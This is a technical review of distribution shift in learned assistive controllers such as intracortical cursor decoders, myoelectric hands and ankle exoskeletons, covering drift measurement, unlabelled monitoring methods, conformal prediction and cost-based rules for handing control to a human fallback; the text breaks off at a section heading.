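# Distribution shift and handover to humans in learned assistive controllers

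## How learned assistive controllers work and what can change under them

Assistive devices such as brain-computer interfaces, powered prostheses, exoskeletons and robot arms turn signals from a disabled person, or from sensors on the device, into movement. In older designs an engineer sets that translation by hand, whereas a learned controller is a model fitted to recorded examples. A decoder is a learned controller, or part of one, that estimates the user's intent from brain or muscle signals.

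Such a model works well only while the data it receives in use resemble the data it was fitted to. The data can change because electrodes move, users tire, or users do things that nobody recorded beforehand. Any such change is a distribution shift. Engineers can refit the model, or they can have the device detect problems and pass control to someone or something else. Much of the evidence on both remedies comes from stored recordings, simulated users and short laboratory sessions, and little comes from disabled people's homes, so it matters whether results from one setting hold in another.

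### Four devices

An intracortical brain-computer interface picks up signals from electrodes in the cortex and so bypasses the damaged path from brain to muscle. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, worked with T15, a man of 45 whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) has left paralysed and with severely impaired speech. He has four arrays of 64 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. Every 10 milliseconds the software computes two numbers per electrode, one for how often nearby neurons fired and one for the power of the signal. The resulting list of 512 numbers, f, goes through a linear decoder:

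vₜ = α vₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) g D fₜ

Here v is the cursor's velocity, D is a matrix of learned weights, and g is a speed gain. The constant α, about 0.9 in these sessions, sets how much of the previous velocity carries over. A high value makes the path smooth but the cursor slow to turn. A separate linear model detects attempted clicks.

A muscle-controlled prosthetic hand uses the electrical activity of the muscles that remain in the arm. In *Unravelling Influence Factors in Pattern Recognition Myoelectric Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded this activity with six skin electrodes on the forearms of ten people with intact limbs, and checked their findings on stored data from five amputees. Their software cuts the signal into 200-millisecond windows, computes a few features of each, such as mean amplitude, and uses them to assign the window to one of seven classes: open hand,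 closed hand, four wrist movements, and rest. In a working prosthesis, the motors then carry out the chosen movement.

*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) describes an ankle exoskeleton in the form of a pair of motorised boots. A neural network uses about one second of recent movement data from motion sensors and ankle encoders to estimate gait phase, which is how far the wearer has got through the current stride. The controller then converts phase into ankle torque using a curve whose shape depends on the estimated speed and slope. It works from how the legs are already moving and does not decode the wearer's intention. The fitting data came from nine people who walked and jogged on a treadmill.

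For wheelchair-mounted robot arms, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, combined the user's joystick command with an action that the robot generates itself:

a = β a_robot + (1 − β) a_user

A shared-autonomy controller can combine the user's joystick commands with its own, using a weight β between 0 and 1 to set its share. One network infers the current task from the user's commands so far, and another reproduces what the user did in that task on earlier days. A discriminator, trained to tell familiar behaviour from unfamiliar, sets β. After the user has opened the fridge often enough, the arm can finish the task. When the user tries something new, β falls towards zero and the joystick alone moves the arm.

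### Calibration and two ways of testing

Calibration fits the controller to a user. According to the review *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, designers of brain-computer interfaces collect neural signals together with the movements the user intends, and tune the decoder on these pairs. A paralysed person cannot demonstrate the intended movement, so the experimenter has to prescribe it.

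In Singer-Clark and colleagues' task, eight targets surround a central one. When a target turns green, the computer moves the cursor to it while T15 attempts the movement that would take it there. During this open-loop phase, his brain activity has no effect on the screen. Every two or three seconds, the software refits D by linear regression, assuming he is trying to move straight towards the green target, and tests the new decoder in the background. Once the decoder's average error in direction falls below 80°, it begins to share control of the cursor, and when the error reaches 60°, the assistance ends. On his first attempt, T15 had full control after 34 seconds and reached a target unaided after 40.

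The procedure depends on known targets, so the user has to work through prescribed trials. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that the user cannot use the device for anything else during these trials. The other devices get their examples in other ways. Wang's participants held each motion four times, for up to five seconds each time. The robot arm accumulates examples during ordinary use, and the exoskeleton's network was trained beforehand on other people's strides.

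An offline test runs stored recordings through a controller and compares the output with what the user presumably wanted. It takes little effort and tests every candidate on the same data. Singer-Clark and colleagues replayed one set of recordings through decoders built on different groups of electrodes, and found that the average error in direction was 40° with a single array and 39° with all four. In a closed-loop test, the user sees what the device does and reacts to it. A recording cannot show how the user would react to a new decoder, because the corrections in it were responses to the mistakes of the decoder in use at the time.

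Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, attribute the disappointing performance of some offline-tuned decoders to interactions between decoder, user and task that the usual calibration leaves out. Few people have implanted electrodes, so large closed-loop comparisons of decoders are hard to arrange. Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Less is more*, instead had 48 able-bodied people steer a cursor through a simulator that converts finger movements into artificial neural firing rates. People whose decoder was built around nine preset velocities hit 93% of targets, compared with 56%, 39% and 26% for three decoders that allowed any velocity. Because the simulator relies on healthy hand movements, those percentages may not carry over to paralysed users. But a monkey with implanted electrodes also did better with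 the preset velocities, succeeding 61% of the time compared with 37% for a conventional decoder.

The exoskeleton's torque alters the wearer's gait, which changes the sensor readings that the controller receives. Tourk and colleagues note that this feedback loop typically makes results worse than offline tests suggest, and can make a poor implementation unstable.

### Measuring control

Angle error is the angle between the direction the decoder moves the cursor and the straight line to the target. Perfect decoding gives 0°, and random movement averages 90°. It is calculated as if the user were always aiming straight at the target, and it can stay well above zero even when control is good. In an example from Singer-Clark and colleagues, the cursor jitters for half a second before the user reacts, then moves directly to the target for another half second. The movement looks quite natural, but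 its average angle error is about 45°.

R-squared compares decoded values ŷ with intended values y, whose mean is ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

An R-squared of 1 means the decoded velocity matches the intended velocity perfectly, 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a negative value means it is worse than that guess. A constant offset lowers R-squared even when the decoded velocity rises and falls exactly with the intended one, so a low value can result from an offset or from a failure to follow those changes.

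Bits per second measures how much a user gets done by selecting targets. Pandarinath and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, subtract wrong selections from correct ones, multiply by log₂(N − 1), where N is the number of targets, and divide by the time taken. The subtraction accounts for the backspace that each error would require. With eight targets and one net correct selection per second, the result is 2.8 bits per second. Comparing rates from different grids takes some care, because a selection among more targets carries more bits. T15 averaged 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares, which equals one net correct selection every 2.6 seconds. His earlier rate of 1.67 on 36 larger squares equals one every 3.1 seconds, so his pace improved much less than his bit rate, although the squares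 had also become harder to hit.

### What changes

The cursor shows the kinds of shift most clearly. Many electrodes in motor cortex record more activity for some intended directions than for others, and researchers often describe this by cosine tuning:

r(θ) = b + m cos(θ − θₚ)

The firing rate r for an intended direction θ depends on a baseline b, a preferred direction θₚ and a modulation strength m.

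If only b changes, the decoder applies its old weights to the surplus activity and pushes the cursor steadily to one side, whatever the user does. Wilson and colleagues give an example from T5, another participant with a cursor decoder. With outdated baselines, the decoder's R-squared was −0.21, although its output still followed his intended movements. Updating the baselines raised R-squared to 0.23 without any change to the weights.

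A change in θₚ or m does more damage, because activity that used to accompany an attempt to move left may now accompany an attempt to move up. In a second example from T5, correcting the baselines left R-squared at −0.016, while refitting the decoder with known targets brought it to 0.53. Software can correct baselines continuously without knowing what the user wants, but when tuning changes, the decoder needs new weights, and standard methods of fitting them require either known targets or good guesses at the targets.

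Machine-learning researchers often speak of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct outputs does not. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a review of interfaces that record from the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG), names covariate shift as a common cause of failing performance. The term does not fit the cursor well. Once a baseline has moved, the same firing rates stand for a different intention, so the relation has changed too, even if every preferred direction is intact. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) reserves "model drift" for changes in the relation between signal and intention, and notes that other researchers use similar terms for any change in the signal.

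The task can also change while the brain and electrodes stay the same. Singer-Clark and colleagues asked T15 to say a word aloud while he was moving the cursor. His median time to acquire a target rose to 4.51 seconds, compared with 3.37 to 3.51 seconds in the conditions without speech. The beep that prompted the word did not slow him when he stayed silent. His decoder's training examples contained no speech, and some of his electrodes respond to both speech and cursor movement.

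Raising the arm can be enough to make a prosthetic hand's classifier less accurate. Wang and colleagues obtained over 98% accuracy when they fitted and tested the classifier with the arm and electrodes in the same positions. Accuracy fell by 14–21% when they tested in another arm position or after a small displacement of the electrodes. Signals from the same hand motion differed enough between these conditions that a classifier could tell the conditions apart 96% of the time. These figures come from offline tests on able-bodied people holding prescribed postures, though the amputees' data suggested a similar effect for arm position. With the exoskeleton, many more movements are missing from the training data. The network will still output a gait phase when the wearer sits down or does a lunge.

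Sensors can also fail. In data from T11, a third cursor user, Pun and colleagues matched sharp spikes in angle error to trials with lost wireless data packets or implausibly large signals. Refitting the decoder seldom fixes a momentary fault. Singer-Clark's system instead replaces an electrode's readings with its average values when four of the last five are implausibly high, so that the faulty electrode stops affecting the cursor.

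These shifts are different from noise. Neural signals fluctuate over tens of milliseconds in ways unrelated to the intended movement, which can make a cursor tremble around the right path. Smoothing removes part of this effect. Drift is shift that builds up over minutes, days or months, so averaging over a few seconds doesn't remove it. Pun and colleagues say its causes include changes in the neurons' tuning, learning, tissue reactions, ageing materials and tiny movements of the array. Baselines can move within minutes, whereas tuning often changes over days.

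### Changes in the person

A decoder fitted to one person often works poorly for another. For EEG, Cecotti and colleagues point to differences in skull thickness and cortical folding. They also describe changes within one person: fatigue lowers signal quality, conductive gel dries, and practice narrows brain activity that was widespread at first. A user's improvement can therefore cause distribution shift.

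Users can also change their strategy. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed T15 as he used one decoder for attempted speech and another for the cursor. He began by voicing his words and gradually switched to silent mouthing, which he found less effortful. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. In prompted tests, the decoder got 96.5% of silent words right, against more than 99% of voiced ones. Fatigue also affected accuracy. For someone with advancing ALS, a less tiring method may well be worth a few wrong words. With the cursor, he stopped imagining a hand on a mouse and came to rely on what he called intuition.

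Users also respond to a failing decoder. Pun and colleagues suggest that someone whose cursor pulls to one side may push harder against it, pause, or go along with the pull in the hope that automatic correction will reset it. Each response changes the neural signal again, so a shift measured in closed loop may combine the original fault with the user's attempts to cope with it.

### Who or what can take over

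Handover is the transfer of control from the learned controller to a person, who may be the user, a caregiver or a remote operator. The fallback is whatever the device does, or the user relies on, after the handover.

When β is zero, the joystick alone drives the robot arm, so the user can take back control with the device already in hand and finish the task, though laboriously. A cursor decoder has no equivalent setting, because the 512 numbers cannot move the cursor without D. Returning control through the same neural signal requires another decoder or a fresh calibration.

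T15 has an eye tracker that lets him select on-screen buttons by looking at them, and he uses it to switch the neural cursor on and off. How well gaze could replace the neural cursor depends on the task. On the grid of small squares, Card and colleagues measured 0.80 bits per second with gaze, where the neural cursor had averaged 2.90. On the large squares, gaze had the higher rate, at 2.59 against 1.67, although the neural figure dates from before the researchers improved the cursor's speed settings. Gaze tracking is subject to shift too, and T15 may have to recalibrate it when he or the monitor moves or the lighting changes. If it becomes too inaccurate for him to reach the recalibration button, a care partner can take over with an ordinary mouse. T15 also has a head-operated mouse, with which he types about six words a minute.

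A caregiver can do nearly anything the user asks, provided that the caregiver is within reach and the user is able to ask. T15's speech and cursor decoders use the same implanted arrays, so a recording fault could disable both the cursor and the speech he would use to call for help, although his eye tracker would still work.

Control can also pass to a simpler controller, such as the one in a conventional prosthetic hand, where the strength of the muscle signal at two sites drives the motors directly. This controller offers fewer functions than a classifier and still depends on muscles and electrodes that may have caused the problem. Lastly, the device can go passive. When Tourk's exoskeleton switches off, its actuators unspool and the boots stop resisting or assisting the ankle.

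The value of handing control back depends on what the user can do without the device, so a car that returns control to its driver is a poor model for most of these cases. The driver has working hands and feet, and the steering wheel works whether or not the automation does. T15 can move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but his device replaces the ability he would need to take over. The exoskeleton comes closest to the car when its wearer can walk without it, as Tourk's participants could. A wearer who needs the torque to walk would be in T15's position, possibly in mid-stride.

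### Measuring a monitor

A monitor is a component that estimates, during use, whether the controller can be relied on. It can raise a false alarm when control is good or miss a failure when control is bad. Recall is the share of truly bad moments that it flags, and specificity is the share of good moments that it leaves alone. Youden's J combines them:

J = recall + specificity − 1

With recall of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8, J is 0.7. A monitor that always raises the alarm has perfect recall, zero specificity and a J of zero. A monitor can be this useless and still have high accuracy. About four-fifths of the windows in the offline test set of Tourk and colleagues belonged to one class, so a monitor that always gave that answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

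Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad moment scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A large area does not guarantee a good threshold. One candidate monitor that Tourk and colleagues tried had an area of 0.988, but its J was only 70.9% at the threshold they had fixed from the training data. J would have been 89.5% at the best threshold for the test data, but that threshold could not have been known in advance.

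These figures also depend on how the testers define "bad". In Tourk's outdoor test, observers labelled walking and jogging as in-distribution and everything else as out-of-distribution, so recall is the share of unfamiliar movement that the monitor caught. That is related to, but not the same as, the share of moments when the torque would have done harm.

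## The theory of spotting unreliable control and deciding to give it up

Calculating recall and specificity requires labels, which a monitor lacks in daily use. When T15 opens an email, the software has no record of where he wants the cursor to go, so it cannot compute the angle error. The designer has to choose another quantity that the software can compute from the signals and that rises when control gets worse.

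### Families of monitor

One family compares the inputs from a recent stretch of use with inputs from a time when control was good. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] dx

Here p is the density of the inputs in the good period and q their density now. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If both are Gaussian, with k channels, means μ and covariance matrices Σ, the integral becomes

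D = ½ [tr(Σ_Q⁻¹ Σ_P) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) − k + ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P)]

Suppose one channel has a variance of 1 and its mean has moved by one standard deviation. The trace is 1, the squared shift is 1, k is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so D = ½ (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) = 0.5 nats. The unit is nats because the logarithm is natural.

Divergences of independent channels add up. A hundred channels that each move by a tenth of a standard deviation give 0.5 nats, the same as one channel that moves by a full standard deviation, so an engineer cannot tell from the total whether one electrode has failed or the whole array has drifted a little. D also depends on the order of P and Q. If a channel's standard deviation doubles and its mean stays the same, D is 0.32 nats with the old distribution as P and 0.81 with the new one as P. Pun and colleagues use the Gaussian formula in MINDFUL, a drift score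 for cursor decoders, and point out that uneven movement can raise the score. For example, someone who spends a minute scrolling down a page produces an unusual mix of inputs although nothing is wrong.

A distance can also be computed for a single input, usually from the features inside a trained network. But the network has learned only the features it needed for its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

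The second family uses disagreement within an ensemble. The designer fits several models to the same data from different random starting points and takes the variance of their outputs:

U(x) = (1/M) Σ (ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

M is the number of models, ŷᵢ is the output of model i, and ȳ is their average. The models agree on inputs where the training data settle the answer, but can disagree on others, although they may still all make the same mistake. The exoskeleton of Tourk and colleagues switches off when seven networks disagree about gait phase. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, and so shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They tested a related method, which puts a probability distribution over a model's last-layer weights, and found that it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. A controller fitted on nine people probably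 has too little data to have this problem, but a manufacturer that pools data from thousands of users might run into it.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to detect only harmful shifts. Their monitor draws many alternative versions of a classifier's last layer, measures how often each one contradicts the classifier on a batch of inputs, and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this on batches of familiar data gives a range of normal values, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new batch exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of that range. About 5% of batches will then cause false alarms when there is no shift. The proof that the monitor catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones depends on assumptions about the shift. The tests used images and hospital records, where a monitor can wait for a whole batch,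 which the controller of an assistive hand or ankle device cannot always do.

A third family of methods uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. After training on familiar data, it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. This failed for Tourk and colleagues, probably because many of their unfamiliar activities involved standing or sitting still, and a nearly constant signal is easy to rebuild even for a network not trained on such signals. Another approach is to fit a probability density to the familiar data and flag improbable inputs, but Li and colleagues found that a better density model can be a worse detector. An improbable input does not always mean that conditions have changed, and the density of familiar data contains no information about what unfamiliar data will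 look like.

The easiest monitor to add is the controller's own confidence. A prosthetic hand's classifier typically gives each of its seven motions a probability, and the designer can treat a low maximum as a warning. But these probabilities assume that one of the seven motions is correct. A familiar muscle signal halfway between two grips can therefore produce low confidence, while an unfamiliar eighth motion may be classified as the third with high confidence. When Li and colleagues set confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed, averaged over many image classifiers. The cursor decoder described earlier has no confidence to monitor, because its linear map outputs a velocity without a probability.

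Confidence is better at estimating accuracy over a whole batch. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of the labelled examples, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 25% of a later, unlabelled batch falls below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 25%. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The paper also proves that no such method can work in general.

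### What a monitor cannot learn without labels

Cosine tuning makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose that overnight the preferred direction θₚ of every channel rotates by 90° anticlockwise. The firing rate r(θ) becomes

r′(θ) = b + m cos(θ − θₚ − 90°) = r(θ − 90°)

When the user now tries to move in direction θ, the channels together produce the pattern that used to accompany θ − 90°. For example, when he tries to move up, the decoder receives the old pattern for right, and the cursor goes right. If he aims equally often in all directions, the decoder receives the same mix of patterns over a session as before, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new input distributions is zero. The members of an ensemble agree as much as before, an autoencoder reconstructs the inputs as accurately, and any confidence score keeps its old distribution, even though the angle error is 90°,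 which is no better than chance.

The user's attempts to compensate need not change this. If he keeps aiming straight at the target, the cursor circles it at a constant distance while his aim sweeps evenly through every direction. A monitor that followed behaviour over several seconds might still detect the problem, because the cursor would orbit and seldom click. Real tuning also changes less uniformly than in this example. In the recordings of Pun and colleagues, preferred directions moved by very different amounts on different channels, which alters how the channels vary together and so leaves a trace in the inputs. The example proves only that a change in tuning need not leave such a trace. A prompted trial with a known target would reveal the rotation within seconds.

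Garg and colleagues state the general result that labelled old data and unlabelled new data are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes how the correct output now depends on the input. Without such an assumption, the same unlabelled data are compatible with different error rates. For example, an increase in the activity that used to go with downward movement may mean that the user is scrolling or that the baselines have shifted.

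The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs x changes but the relation between x and y does not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common method for this case, which reweights the old labelled examples so that their inputs match the new mix, then measures accuracy on the reweighted set. In the rotation example the mix has not changed, so every weight is 1 and the estimate equals the old accuracy. For intracortical decoders, the assumption therefore fails in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

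Monitors can also raise false alarms. T15's decoder reduces 512 numbers to two, so the inputs can move in at least 510 independent directions without affecting the cursor. If an electrode has a weight of zero and its mean rises by three standard deviations, the divergence is 4.5 nats, but the cursor behaves exactly as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises statistical tests on inputs in general because they do not account for the model's performance and so can prompt unnecessary retraining. For a paralysed user, that could mean another set of prescribed trials. Monitoring the decoder's output as well as its input removes some of these alarms, but it does not help detect the rotation, which leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged too.

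### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction differs from the other families in that it comes with a guarantee. It replaces a single output with a set of possible outputs, built so that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate. The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out formally. For a prosthetic hand and an error rate α of 10%, it would go like this:

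1. Fit the classifier, then collect 99 further examples for which the intended motion is known.
2. Score each example by how badly the classifier did on it. One choice of score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct motion.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the formula given in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). With n = 99 this is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest. Suppose its value is 0.7.
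4. For each new input, keep every motion whose score would be 0.7 or less, which here means every motion with a probability of at least 0.3.

The device can use the size of the set to monitor whether its control is reliable. If the classifier gives "close hand" 0.8, the set contains only that motion and the hand can close. If it gives "close hand" 0.5 and "open hand" 0.35, both stay in the set, and the device might hold still or ask the user.

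The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new example is no different in kind from the other 99, its still unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This chance does not depend on the quality of the classifier, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all situations, known as marginal coverage, so it can hold even if the hand is unreliable in some of them, such as reaching for a shelf. Someone who has the arm lowered 80% of the time could get 95% coverage with the arm lowered and only 70% with it raised, and the average would still be 90% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90).

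More precisely, "no different in kind" means exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if reordering them, new example included, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A new session breaks this condition. If 99 scores come from Monday and the hundredth comes from Thursday, after the electrodes have moved, Thursday's score will tend to be among the highest, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Exchangeability can also fail within a session, because 99 consecutive windows from one held grip resemble each other far more than they resemble a window from the next grip. After a change like the 90° rotation, prediction sets around the cursor's direction would stay the same size, but most of them would miss the intended direction.

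Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does without exchangeability. After each prediction it adjusts the working error rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, one miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over T predictions the share of misses differs from α by at most

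(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

however the data arise. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, apply this bound to an assistive robot arm, with that same step size, and caution that real deployments do not last for ever. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the bound comes to 181/T. It takes 1,810 predictions to guarantee a miss rate below 20%, and 18,100 to guarantee one between 9% and 11%.

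The guarantee also holds only over the long run. An adaptive method with a 10% error target could meet it over a ten-hour day even if nearly all of its misses fell within a single hour. Later work tries to shorten such spells. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods, under some smoothness conditions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses new data to revise earlier errors so that the prediction sets adapt sooner.

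For assistive devices, the harder requirement is errₜ, which tells the update rule after each prediction whether the set contained the truth. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a legged robot, which senses the terrain by walking over it. A cursor decoder has no record of where its user meant to go unless the target was prescribed or the user corrects the result. Zhao's arm likewise depends on examples in which the user's intended action is known. Adaptive conformal prediction therefore does not assume exchangeability, but it needs a steady supply of labels, and the lack of labels was the reason for building a monitor.

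### When to hand over

Suppose that a monitor does supply a probability p that the controller's next action will be wrong. The device still needs a rule for acting on it. The standard one goes back to Chow, who in 1970 analysed classifiers that may decline to answer. Let an error cost c_e, a handover c_h, and a correct action nothing. Carrying on has an expected cost of p·c_e, and handing over costs c_h. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

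p > c_h / c_e

If a handover costs 1 and an error costs 10, the device should hand over when the probability of an error exceeds 0.10. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds the condition that a handover must cost less than an error, since otherwise the device should never give up control. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies with the input. This suits assistive devices because the cost of stopping a robot arm is low when its hand is empty and higher when it is holding a cup of tea over someone's lap.

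Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), his rule does poorly when the estimates of them are far off. Suppose that the true p is 0.30 after a shift but the monitor's estimate is still 0.05. The device carries on at an expected loss of 3 per action, compared with 1 for a handover. Calibration, which adjusts estimated probabilities to match observed frequencies, can correct this on familiar data, but Garg and colleagues note that the correction seldom holds on unfamiliar data. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value.

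Chow's rule treats handing over as a fixed cost with a safe outcome. In assistive use the fallback, whether a caregiver or an eye tracker, can fail as well. Let q be the probability that the fallback fails, and let that failure cost as much as an error by the controller. Handing over now costs c_h + q·c_e, and it is worthwhile when

p > c_h / c_e + q

The threshold has gone up by q, the probability that the fallback fails. With c_h = 1, c_e = 10 and q = 0.3, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so the device should keep control even when its estimated chance of error is one in three. Once q reaches 0.9, the threshold is 1 and handover is never justified, however likely an error is. If a failed fallback has a cost c_f that differs from c_e, the threshold becomes (c_h + q·c_f) / c_e. This might apply to an exoskeleton that goes slack under someone who cannot stand without it.

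The value of q has to be the one that applies when the alarm sounds, which may be much worse than the average. Suppose a user calls for help by speech, and their cursor and speech decoders share electrodes, as T15's do. On an ordinary day the call might fail 5% of the time, which gives a threshold of 0.15. During a recording fault that corrupts both decoders, it might fail 90% of the time. A designer who used the 5% figure would have the device give up control when the user probably couldn't call anyone to take over.

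The rule also treats each action as a separate decision, but a handover usually spans many actions. A decoder that produces a new velocity every 10 milliseconds cannot sensibly pass control back and forth at that rate, so p has to describe the next several seconds, and c_h has to account for getting control back.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the safe policy will bring the error rate down if it stays in charge long enough. In their driving simulator, they trained a fast policy at speeds of up to 30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 40. The fast policy lasted 19.4 seconds on average before a crash or the 40-second limit. A controller that switched to a cautious policy when its conformal bound grew too large lasted 37.8 seconds, but it drove at 24 metres per second, compared with the fast policy's average of 35. The result depends on having a cautious policy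 that works in the new conditions. A simulated car can slow down, but many users of assistive devices have no equivalent fallback.

Learning to defer fits the handover rule to data. The designer trains the rule, often together with the controller, on examples that record both the right answer and what the person did in the same situation. The rule can then hand over the cases that the person handles better than the controller, which may differ from the cases where the controller is weakest. In the terms used above, q becomes a function of the situation, and the device compares p(x) with c_h / c_e + q(x). To estimate q(x), though, someone has to record how the user or caregiver performs in many situations, including rare and dangerous ones, and people with severe paralysis have little energy to spare for that. A learned rule may also do no better than a simple threshold. When Huang and colleagues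 used reinforcement learning to learn how to use the conformal bound, the resulting driver lasted 25.0 seconds in the test where plain switching had lasted 37.8 seconds.

### False alarms over a day

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible in a test can still be noticeable in daily life. Tourk and colleagues set their exoskeleton's threshold above 99.5% of the scores on the training data, giving a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on those data. If that rate applied to each step, someone who takes 5,000 steps a day would wrongly lose assistance on 25 of them. Tourk and colleagues cite earlier work in which users' trust fell when assistance unexpectedly disappeared on 2–5% of steps, or 100 to 250 steps in such a day. Losing it on 25 may therefore be tolerable for a healthy walker.

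The 0.5% applies to windows of sensor data, and the exoskeleton evaluates about a hundred overlapping windows per second. If 5,000 steps take 45 minutes, 0.5% of that time is 13.5 seconds. The rate alone does not determine whether those seconds come as a single long dropout or as dozens of brief ones scattered through the day, although the two would feel very different to the wearer.

The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how often control fails. Suppose control fails on 5 of the 5,000 steps and the monitor catches all 5. With the 25 false alarms, there are 30 alarms in total and one in six is genuine, so p after an alarm is about 0.17. With costs of 1 and 10 and a perfect fallback, this is above the threshold of 0.10, so the device should hand over. If the fallback fails 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.40, and the wearer would be better off if the device ignored the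 alarm.

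## What recorded sessions show about drift and its detection

The exoskeleton that fails on 5 steps in 5,000 was a hypothetical example. A real controller's failure rate depends on how fast its signals drift, and researchers can measure the speed of that drift from sessions in which the user was aiming at known targets.

### Five years of one man's signals

Wilson and colleagues had 73 such sessions, recorded over five years from T5, who has a spinal cord injury. T5 has two 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex, and he steered the cursor by trying to move his hand as if it held a joystick. For pairs of sessions, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to the first and ran it on the recording of the second. T5 never steered with these outdated decoders, so the measurements are offline.

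Wilson and colleagues measured drift in the baselines with a normalized bias, which is the constant push the decoder adds to the cursor divided by the average strength of the decoded command when the cursor is far from its target and users try hardest. A value of 1 means the unwanted push is as strong as the user's best effort. Within a session, while the software kept correcting the baselines, the bias averaged 0.118 on the blocks used for fitting and 0.241 on held-out blocks. With a decoder one to two weeks old that still used the baselines from the end of its own session, the median was about 0.79. At that level, full effort against the push would move the cursor at about a fifth of its normal speed, and full effort with it would nearly double the normal speed. The researchers consider control almost impossible by this point.

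The repair is easy because the decoder is linear. If the baselines rise by a list of amounts δ, the output becomes

D(f + δ) = Df + Dδ

Software can estimate the extra term Dδ by averaging commands over a few minutes, during which movements in different directions roughly cancel out, and then subtract it. If movement is unbalanced, as when a user scrolls down a long document for three minutes, the software may subtract part of the downward command along with the drift.

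Subtracting a constant can't correct a change in tuning, because the error depends on the direction in which the user is trying to move. To measure the change, Wilson and colleagues fitted a separate decoder to each session and treated its weights as a direction in a space with one dimension per channel. The angle between two decoders is 0° if they weight the channels in the same proportions and 90° if they have nothing in common. The median angle was 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks. Part of the 41° is presumably estimation error, since two fits to noisy data never agree exactly. The cosines of 41° and 71° are 0.75 and 0.33, so if the useful signal lay exactly along the new weights, the old weights would pick up only a third of it after one to two weeks.

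Median R-squared fell from 0.39 to 0.21 over the same interval. The researchers had corrected the baselines before computing these values, so the drop comes mainly from changes in tuning.

### Two decoders left unchanged

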